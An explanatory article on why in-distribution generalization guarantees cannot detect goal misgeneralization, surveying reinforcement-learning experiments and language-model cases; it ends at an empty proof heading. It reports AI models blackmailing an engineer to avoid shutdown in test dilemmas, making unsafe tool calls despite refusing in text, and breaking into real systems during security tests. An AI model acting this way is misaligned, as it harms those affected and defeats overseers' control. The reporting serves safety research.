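# Why in-distribution generalization guarantees leave goal misgeneralization unaddressed

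## What a generalization guarantee says

A generalization guarantee is a mathematical upper bound on a machine-learning model's average error on new cases, provided that those cases come from the same source as the training data. Goal misgeneralization is a failure that appears when the source changes, in which the model keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known example, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It collected the coin reliably until researchers moved the coin, and then it often ran past it to the end of the level. Even a very strong guarantee could not have ruled this out, because it would have bounded the agent's average error only on levels like those in training, where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

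### Cases, losses and distributions

Training cases might come from a program that generates game levels, or from a company's process for collecting and labeling photographs. The theory treats this source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution D, and treats the sample of n training cases as independent draws from it. The situations the model meets in use follow the deployment distribution D′, which may be the same as D. Any difference between the two distributions is a deployment shift, including any that the model's own actions cause.

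A loss function ℓ scores the model's output on a single case, here from 0 (right) to 1 (as wrong as possible). Averaging the loss over the sample gives the training loss, which anyone with the data can compute. Averaging it over the whole of D, with each case weighted by its probability, gives the expected loss:

R_D(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from D.

Here h is the model, x a situation, y the correct answer for it, and E the average. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R_D(h) is the probability that h errs on the next case from D. Nobody can compute R_D(h) directly, because nobody has all of D. An in-distribution guarantee is a statement that, with high probability over the sample, R_D(h) is at most a stated value.

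Developers usually estimate R_D(h) with a held-out test. They set aside some cases from D before training and score the finished model on them. The separate cases are necessary because a large network can fit its training data by memorizing it, even when the labels are random.

A good score doesn't determine which of several equally good models training has produced. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "cat or dog" fits those photographs perfectly. So does a rule that gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, the optimizer and the order of training makes one such solution more likely than another.

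The coin-collecting agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of a list of correct answers. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards in an episode. The expected return is the average return over situations drawn from D and over any chance events during play. The shortfall from the best attainable expected return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, replaces the expected loss. If the coin is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and every level is winnable, the shortfall is the share of levels on which the agent misses the coin.

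The same translation works for language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a program that marks answers to mathematics problems. Their central quantity is the expected reward, which is the score a model's response receives, averaged over both prompts and responses. The usual theorems don't apply directly because the distribution of responses depends on the model being studied. Zhu and colleagues solve this by drawing the random numbers for text generation in advance, from a distribution that is the same for all models. Each response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the theorems apply.

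### Three guarantees

Take the held-out test first. Training is over, and the model h then meets n fresh cases from D and makes no error on any of them. If its true error rate were above some number ε, the chance of such a clean run would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Setting ε = ln(1/δ)/n makes that chance at most δ. So with confidence 1 − δ,

R_D(h) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

where ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the risk one accepts that the fresh cases were misleadingly easy. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3, and the bound is about 0.0003. An agent that collects the coin in all of 10,000 newly generated levels therefore misses it, with 95 percent confidence, in at most about three levels per 10,000 of the same kind.

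*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives two equally simple bounds for models that do make errors. The first, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, or about 0.012 for the same n and δ. The second is usually tighter, and the zero-error bound above follows from it.

The held-out argument breaks down if one applies it to the training cases themselves, because training has searched for a model that does well on exactly those cases. A guarantee from the training sample has to hold for every model the search might have returned. Blumer and colleagues proved the classic result of this kind in 1989, and Aaronson and colleagues restate it. Let H be the set of models that training can return, and suppose that the correct rule is itself a member of H. If

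n ≥ (C · d / ε) · ln(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training cases, every model h in H that agrees with the correct rule on all of them has R_D(h) ≤ ε. C is a constant, ε is the error rate one is willing to tolerate, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the set is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes to everything above a threshold", d is 1: a single number can come out as yes or no, but of two numbers the smaller can never be a yes while the larger is a no. The more flexible the set of models, the more data the theorem requires.

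VC bounds charge every model in H the same price. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for models that looked plausible from the start. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over models, the prior. Training then yields another distribution over models, Q, which may depend on the data in any way at all. Lamb and colleagues use a sharp bound of this type, and a slightly looser form of it is easier to read. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S, for all Q at once,

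R_D(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / (2n) ).

R_D(Q) is the expected loss under D, averaged over models drawn from Q, and R_S(Q) is the training loss averaged the same way. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior P.

In practice developers deploy one model, so Q puts all its weight on a single h, and the divergence becomes ln(1/P(h)). A common prior halves a model's weight with every extra bit needed to write it down, so the divergence is roughly the model's compressed length in bits times 0.69. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 again, the bound adds about 0.06 to the training loss of a model with a 100-bit description. For a model with a million-bit description it adds about 5.9, which makes the bound useless when the loss cannot exceed 1.

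### What is random, what is fixed, what is averaged

The probability 1 − δ in these statements refers to the draw of the sample. D, the loss function and δ are fixed before the draw, as are H in the VC bound and P in the PAC-Bayes bound. In the held-out bound, the model must also be fixed before the fresh cases are drawn. In the other two, the model may depend on the sample, and the VC dimension and the divergence term account for that dependence. Once the sample is drawn, R_D(h) and the bound are both fixed numbers, and the bound either holds or does not. "Confidence 95 percent" means that the procedure gives a false bound for at most one sample in twenty, not that 95 percent of future cases will go well.

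The bound limits the average error over D. A figure of 0.0003 is compatible with either small errors spread evenly over all cases or complete failure on a few rare ones.

The fresh cases must come from the same D because, in the held-out bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance of a clean run only if each test case independently carries the error probability that R_D(h) measures. Levels from a different generator would also support a bound, but on the expected loss under that generator. Lamb and colleagues describe what sameness requires in a realistic setting, using judges, which are language models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. The certificate for a judge holds as long as the other model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts all stay the same. None of the three formulas contains D′, so applying any of them to deployment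 requires a further assumption linking D′ to D, such as that the two are equal.

### How tight the bounds have become

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For decades, the main complaint about generalization theory for neural networks was that its bounds were vacuous. The networks' VC dimension is typically too large relative to the data for the classical theorem to explain why they succeed. Held-out bounds avoid this problem, but they depend only on the test result and the number of test cases, so they cannot explain why fitting the training data led to a good model. Most of the recent progress has come from combining PAC-Bayes and related bounds with compression.

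*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining. The loss is the average number of bits the model needs per token (a word or a piece of one). Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits. For a model of that design with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits, and the model's top guess for the next token was provably wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for uniform guessing. Bounds for larger versions, up to 849 million parameters, were of similar quality.

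These guarantees are weak, and obtaining them made the model worse. Lotfi and colleagues trained the models in a severely restricted space of parameters to keep the description short, and the resulting model often wrote ungrammatical text. It scored 10.53 bits on validation data, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary model of the same design. The ordinary model's bound was 70.76, which is too high to be informative.

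Part of the trouble was that n was small. Tokens within a document depend on one another, so n had to count whole documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the independence assumption with an inequality that lets each term in a sequence depend on earlier ones, so n could count every token. This gave useful bounds for models that people actually used. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed to two bits per parameter, the bounds were 4.28 bits at 7 billion parameters and 6.39 at 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. However, the bounded quantity is narrower than R_D. It keeps the dataset's contexts fixed and redraws only the next token, so the result does not extend to new contexts, even from the same distribution.

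*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same token-by-token quantity for the Pythia family of open models, trained with the ratio of parameters to data that makes best use of a computing budget. The bounds improved as the models grew, though the largest model, at 12 billion parameters, was excluded because it did not compress properly. In the paper's illustrative calculation, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

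A guarantee obtained by compressing a model applies only to the compressed version, and the original may behave differently. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, avoid this problem by dividing the space of inputs into regions and counting how the data fall among them. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for 30 image classifiers as trained, with up to 600 million parameters. For one large network with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses instead of its number of parameters. With a calibration set of 200,000, the bound was 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing, and 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62. The GPT-2 Small bound became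 vacuous when the calibration set was reduced to 32,000.

The tightest results are for fine-tuning, where only the change to an existing model needs a short description. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning without regard to description length, then trained a compact student to learn from it. The student's update fits into 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the domain. Its guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning.

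Lamb and colleagues came closer still, with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on about 300,000 cases that had a test error of 16.2 percent and a guaranteed error of at most 16.9 percent. With only 792 cases, on a different benchmark, the same kind of judge had a test error of 15.8 percent and a bound of 36 percent. Fine-tuning the larger-sample judge with LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, improved its performance on D, lowering the test error to 14.1 percent, but made the bound vacuous because the update took far more bits to describe.

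Anyone who can collect fresh cases can get a tight guarantee by testing on them, so tightness is not the main obstacle. Lamb and colleagues found that, on their two smallest benchmarks, reserving about a tenth of the data for a held-out test gave a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes did. The 10,000-level test of the coin-collecting agent gives a margin of 0.0003, regardless of the size of the agent's network.

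Finzi and colleagues split the expected loss on new data from D into three parts: the error that no model could avoid, the further error that the trained model makes on its training data, and the gap between training data and new data. Generalization bounds limit the third part. A perfectly tight bound would give R_D(h) exactly, but both Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues restrict their results to deployment on the distribution that supplied the data. For the agent, R_D(h) could be zero, because it averages over levels with the coin at the right-hand end and gives zero weight to levels with the coin anywhere else.

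## What goal misgeneralization is and how experiments have shown it

In the coin game's training levels, the same behavior achieved both the intended goal of collecting the coin and the proxy goal of reaching the end of the level, so success didn't show which goal the agent had learned. The training levels contained no distinguishing situations, which are situations where an agent that competently pursues the proxy goal does badly at the intended goal, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

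A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct. In 2022, two groups of researchers published exact definitions of the term, which differ on what a model must be capable of and how to tell what goal it is pursuing.

### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) informally defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. It occurs when a policy trained on a reward R earns little of R after some aspect of the environment changes, because the policy is still capable but appears to optimize a different reward R′.

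The difficulty lies in "appears to optimize", since any behavior whatever is optimal for some reward, such as one that pays for exactly that behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first treats the policy as an agent, which chooses actions because they serve a goal. The second treats it as a device, a rule that maps observations to actions and serves no goal. Each explanation assigns the trajectory a probability:

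p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior weight of the reward function R, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The terms in the second line have the same meanings for devices d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories it produces in the shifted environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), so this product can be used to rank the candidate goals.

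Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted paths instead of trained networks. Some paths led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Their negative log-probability, where lower means a better explanation, was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the probability that they were agents was 0.9999. Other paths wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorized route. For these, the values were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the probability that they were agents was 0.07.

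The method is hard to apply to anything much larger because it needs a sensible prior over goals and the calculations soon become intractable. In their video-game experiments, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the agent's behavior fit it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean a new prompt or a little fine-tuning. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if it does the corresponding task well there without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with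 the intended one.

The capability condition is the main difference between the two definitions. Suppose an agent's vision can pick out a coin only when it lies beside a wall, and no quick tuning would help. If the agent runs skillfully to the end of the level, it satisfies the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. They describe their notion of capability as provisional and apply it loosely. For their own examples, they ask that the model visibly keep its skills, behave badly without further tuning, and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. They do not require anyone to carry out the tuning.

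### Incompetence, wrong rewards and overfitting

After a shift, an agent in CoinRun, the coin game, may also die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues count these capability failures separately. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned components, one predicting how the world will respond to its actions and the other estimating reward. A better predictor should make the policy more competent. But if the reward estimate is systematically biased, a better predictor also lets the policy plan more effectively toward the wrong goal, so an intervention that normally improves generalization can do harm.

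A wrong reward can produce the same behavior for a different reason. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, it would run past displaced coins and receive full reward. In the actual experiment, the agent received reward only for reaching the coin, so it got none when it missed. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how well the behavior scores on the reward function used in training, which is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in goal misgeneralization as correct but incomplete, because it fitted more than one goal.

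Outside games, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They suggest that the fine-tuning used mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" was as good a goal as the intended one. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy.

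Overfitting is easier to distinguish from goal misgeneralization because an ordinary held-out test exposes it. An overfitted model does well on its training sample but badly on new cases from D. Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, requires skills that generalize. Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for it. The training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise reinforcement learning tends to produce memorized sequences of actions that fail after a distribution shift. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and much less after the shift. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, since training may still arrive at the intended goal. But a generalization bound certifies a small gap between performance on the sample and on new cases from D, and that gap is no evidence against goal misgeneralization because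 one should expect it to be small when goal misgeneralization occurs.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games built to study generalization. A generator creates the levels, and a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Unless they state otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only screen pixels as input.

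In CoinRun the only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. The coin lay next to a wall in every training level and at a random accessible place in the test, where the agent generally ignored it. In an ordinary held-out test, with the coin still by the wall, any agent good enough to survive the obstacles would have succeeded, whether it was seeking the coin or running to the right.

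Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, testing on 1,000 episodes with levels the agent had not seen in training. As a control, they made the coin invisible, and the average reward hardly changed. The agent therefore seems to have earned its points on displaced coins by bumping into them on the way. Langosco and colleagues' agent did not ignore the coin quite as completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have. In both studies, adding levels with displaced coins to the training greatly reduced the failure.

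The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to run to the right, since the coin always lay beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. A held-out test could not have revealed this either, because every wall in the training distribution was solid.

The agent in the same experiment was trained using two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The networks were trained together on the same correct reward but learned different proxies, and only the actor's showed in the agent's behavior. Over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In episodes with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate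 peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, at the spot where the coin used to be, but the actor went straight past that spot.

Langosco and colleagues then trained an agent, in the form of a mouse, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When it was placed at random instead, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, which made the corner an imperfect guide. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. A held-out test of the original agent would have used new mazes with the cheese still in the corner, where the agent would have found it.

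The coin and cheese experiments both pit a visible object against a position. A second maze experiment compared color with shape instead. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasions when it got stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). It had generalized by color instead of shape. Testing it on more mazes with yellow lines would have shown that it could find them, but not that it was following their color.

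Whether the gem result is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The reward function still rewards the agent for reaching a coin in the middle of a level, but the training reward doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute for a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the gem result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

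In the last game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. In a held-out test on levels with the training ratio of chests to keys, the agent would have opened chests efficiently.

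Keys and Chests is the mildest of these cases. Collecting surplus keys delays the reward but doesn't prevent it, unless the agent gets stuck on the inventory display. The return was much lower on the test levels than in training, but the two kinds of level may differ in how many chests the agent can open, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

### Following a bad guide and asking needless questions

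Shah and colleagues found a more damaging case in an agent that other researchers had built to study cultural transmission, or learning by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and five colored spheres, which it must visit in an order that changes at random between episodes. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one, and its observations include its past reward. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent and sometimes dropped out partway. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone. It got no reward for following as such, although one part of the training required it to predict where the bot was.

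For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its observations included the penalties, so it had all the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert and explore. An ordinary held-out test would have generated new worlds and new orders but kept the expert, and the agent would have looked like a quick and reliable learner.

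A different kind of shift, turning the same agent's view upside down, left it stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. This was incompetence, whereas following the anti-expert to every wrong sphere takes skill. The incompetent failure was less harmful, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of about 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues' next example uses only prompting, with no reinforcement learning or change to the model's weights. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, a prompt with ten worked dialogues. In each one, a computer system evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns. They then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.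 Gopher generated the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it tended to generate a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it generated "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had typed 6.

According to the prompt, the system gives the value of the expression once all the variables are known, so the instructions did not call for a question. The behavior fits the goal of asking the user at least one thing before answering, which every example in the prompt had satisfied. Here the ten dialogues serve as the training data, and a held-out test would consist of more expressions with two unknowns. That test might have revealed arithmetic errors, such as giving 6 + u as −4 after learning that u was −4, but it would not have produced any needless questions. Shah and colleagues also built two grid games in which the agent's own success or learning causes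 the shift.

### Whether the goal is only the observer's description

All of these accounts infer a system's goals from its behavior. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that researchers can observe only the behavior, so the examples establish "behavioral" goal misgeneralization and leave open which goal, if any, a system has learned. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, similarly said in an interview quoted in the review that the system may just be following a wrong heuristic and that "goal" is partly a shorthand.

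The objection is valid but limited, and both definitions allow for it. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require a model to represent its goal or to want to pursue it. Generalization guarantees and the failure they miss also concern behavior. An agent that runs past the coin incurs the same loss whether its network stores something like "the right-hand end is good" or only a set of reflexes.

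Describing a system as having a goal is still useful if it helps predict what the system will do in untested situations. The permeable wall experiment is the best evidence that it can. If the agent's goal was to "run to the right", it would pass through the wall, and if its goal was to "go to the wall", it would stop or turn back. The result favored the first description in every case. But the experiment also counts against saying that the whole system has one goal, because the actor and the critic appeared to have different ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines goals by more than behavior. Its "internally-represented goals" include learned reward models and less explicit representations that play a similar role. To show that a network has a goal in this sense, researchers would have to examine its internal representations.

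In a simple enough system, people can inspect the goal directly instead of inferring it from behavior. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a traveler's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Its goal therefore consists of three weights that anyone can read. The traveler's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. In both training examples, she chose the only non-stop flight, though it flew at night and was not the cheapest. The true weights explain those choices, but so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favor high prices and night flights. An assistant that learns the second set makes the same choices as the traveler as long as exactly one available flight is non-stop and the price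 differences are the same size as in training. If it is offered two non-stop flights that leave at the same time of day, it books the more expensive one.

The objection is strongest for image classifiers. Narla and colleagues (2018) noticed that their skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues interpret the system as a competent ruler detector. The 2023 review points out that the same system fails to detect cancer when the images are more varied, which looks like incompetence. Both descriptions fit, and Langosco and colleagues agree that the distinction is difficult to draw in supervised learning. In a game, researchers can observe how well an agent moves around separately from where it chooses to go, but a classifier only labels images, which leaves little other evidence that it is still capable.

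### Language models that act

Since 2025, the most important shift for language models has been from chat to agentic use, in which a model calls software tools, reads the results and acts again. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out that an agent's inputs are long streams of emails, files and tool outputs instead of short descriptions, and its outputs are commands. An agent also works over many steps, and the surrounding software supplies memory and prompts it to plan. Most alignment training, they argue, has instead rewarded a model for giving the better of two text replies to a short prompt. They describe as preliminary the evidence that such training fails to carry over to agents.

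One of the better-documented cases involves Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In 2025 the company tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had carried over from other parts of training, and whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the training meant to make the model harmless was chat without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, and a held-out test drawn from the same mixture would also have been nearly all chat.

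Their attempts to fix the problem show how a test can stop being informative. They first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the transcripts so that the assistant explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios of this kind, so the blackmail test was in effect in-distribution for it. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such scenarios.

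A very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best result on the original test and did better elsewhere. It used only 3 million tokens of training text, a twenty-eighth of what the near-copies of the test had needed. Even so, Anthropic again reported concerning behavior in 2026, when it tried its auditing tool on a broad range of other simulated deployments.

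These findings show that the safety training had limited reach, but not that Claude 4 had learned a particular proxy goal. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Behavior learned this way may be quite coherent, but nobody has shown that a single goal explains both it and the model's good conduct in chat.

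Two studies of harmful requests come closer to identifying a proxy. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with each request in matched versions, one for plain chat and two for a model with tools that could, for example, start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. They tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In chat, the models refused between 44 and 76 percent of the harmful requests. When the same model had tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe tool call for between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of the requests it had refused in chat. More tests in chat would have measured the refusal rates more precisely but would not have revealed these unsafe tool calls.

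Command R's low figure makes it look better than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B. The comparison between models with and without tools isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompts for models with tools named particular tools, so the wording differed as well as the ability to act.

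In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they studied sometimes refused a harmful request in text while making the tool call that carried it out. They counted 219 such cases even with system prompts that stressed safety. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a goal of avoiding harm. It would be expected if training had instilled something narrower, such as producing a refusal when a request sounds harmful, which would score equally well wherever text is the only output.

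That reading remains a hypothesis. A model might also contradict itself because it coordinates its words and tool calls badly, which would be a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition suggests deciding between these explanations by testing whether a little tuning makes the refusals carry over. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar with a different model. They took chat exercises in which the model should decline a request, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. The model then improved faster on the agentic tests, which suggests that the missing behavior was fairly easy to elicit.

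The clearest demonstration in a language model comes from an artificial experiment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences themselves. Afterward, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second favored pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

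If the designers wanted the model to value affordability, the second copy has misgeneralized, even though both copies were fine-tuned on exactly the same data. New cheese preferences from the same source would be consistent with both values, so a held-out test on them gives no reason to choose between the copies. The result comes from a small model, and the researchers planted both values on purpose. The effect of such documents may also not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training. But it used different documents and a different model, and identical fine-tuning data can still produce models with different values, however long the effect lasts.

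### The complaint that the examples are toys

In 2023, the evidence for goal misgeneralization arguably consisted of toy examples. The review from that year found no cases outside demonstrations and no real-world harm. It noted that some of the differences between training and test were crude. For example, the reward might always be in one corner during training but not reliably be there at test. It also gave a reason to expect few harmful cases. A wrong goal often makes a system visibly bad at its job, and developers are unlikely to deploy such a system.

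Examples of goal misgeneralization refute the claim that a model which succeeds on new cases from its training distribution must have learned the intended goal. One clear counterexample is enough for that, even an artificial one. But the examples provide very little evidence of how often the failure occurs. Shah and colleagues concede this about their own work, since they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail.

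Not all of the cases were designed that way. Shah and colleagues learned of the agent that follows the anti-expert from a researcher on the project that built it, though it took an unusual test to reveal the failure. The skin-cancer classifier came from ordinary medical research, as did a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues described in 2018, which was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. These systems performed real tasks on real images, but they are also the cases in which a wrong goal is hardest to distinguish from incompetence. Claude 4 was a commercial product, much more capable than a chat demonstration, and no one designed its safety training to leave a gap, but the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario.

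Harm has since occurred outside a simulation, although it is uncertain whether goal misgeneralization caused it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. However, a model that pursued the intended goal and believed its instructions might have attacked the same systems. Counting the incidents as goal misgeneralization would require evidence of what goal the models were pursuing, beyond the fact that they were wrong about where they were.

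The frequency of goal misgeneralization remains largely unmeasured. Many features of the world stay constant throughout any training run. To estimate the frequency, Shah and colleagues suggested varying these features at test time and recording what fraction of the changes expose a misgeneralized goal.

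## Why the guarantee cannot separate two policies that agree in training

Ordinary held-out tests would have missed the failure in the coin, maze and key games for the same reason. On training levels the intended policy and the proxy policy earn the same score, so a limit on the average score there cannot hold for one and fail for the other. The full argument has five steps:

1. An in-distribution guarantee limits only R_D(h), the expected loss on cases drawn from D.
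2. The intended policy and the proxy policy behave alike on every case that D can produce.
3. Their expected losses under D are therefore equal, and any true upper limit on one is a true upper limit on the other.
4. The deployment distribution D′ contains distinguishing situations, in which the proxy policy does badly by the intended goal.
5. The guarantee is therefore compatible with failure in those situations.

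Step 1 follows from the definition of a guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) add in *Alignment via Generalization* that a model can fail an important requirement even with no estimation error (the sample represents D perfectly) and no optimization error (training has found the best available model). Their example is a cow detector trained and evaluated on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on sand.

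Steps 2 and 4 are factual claims about a particular pair of policies and a particular deployment. They hold in the coin experiment because the researchers designed it to satisfy them.

### Proof of step 3

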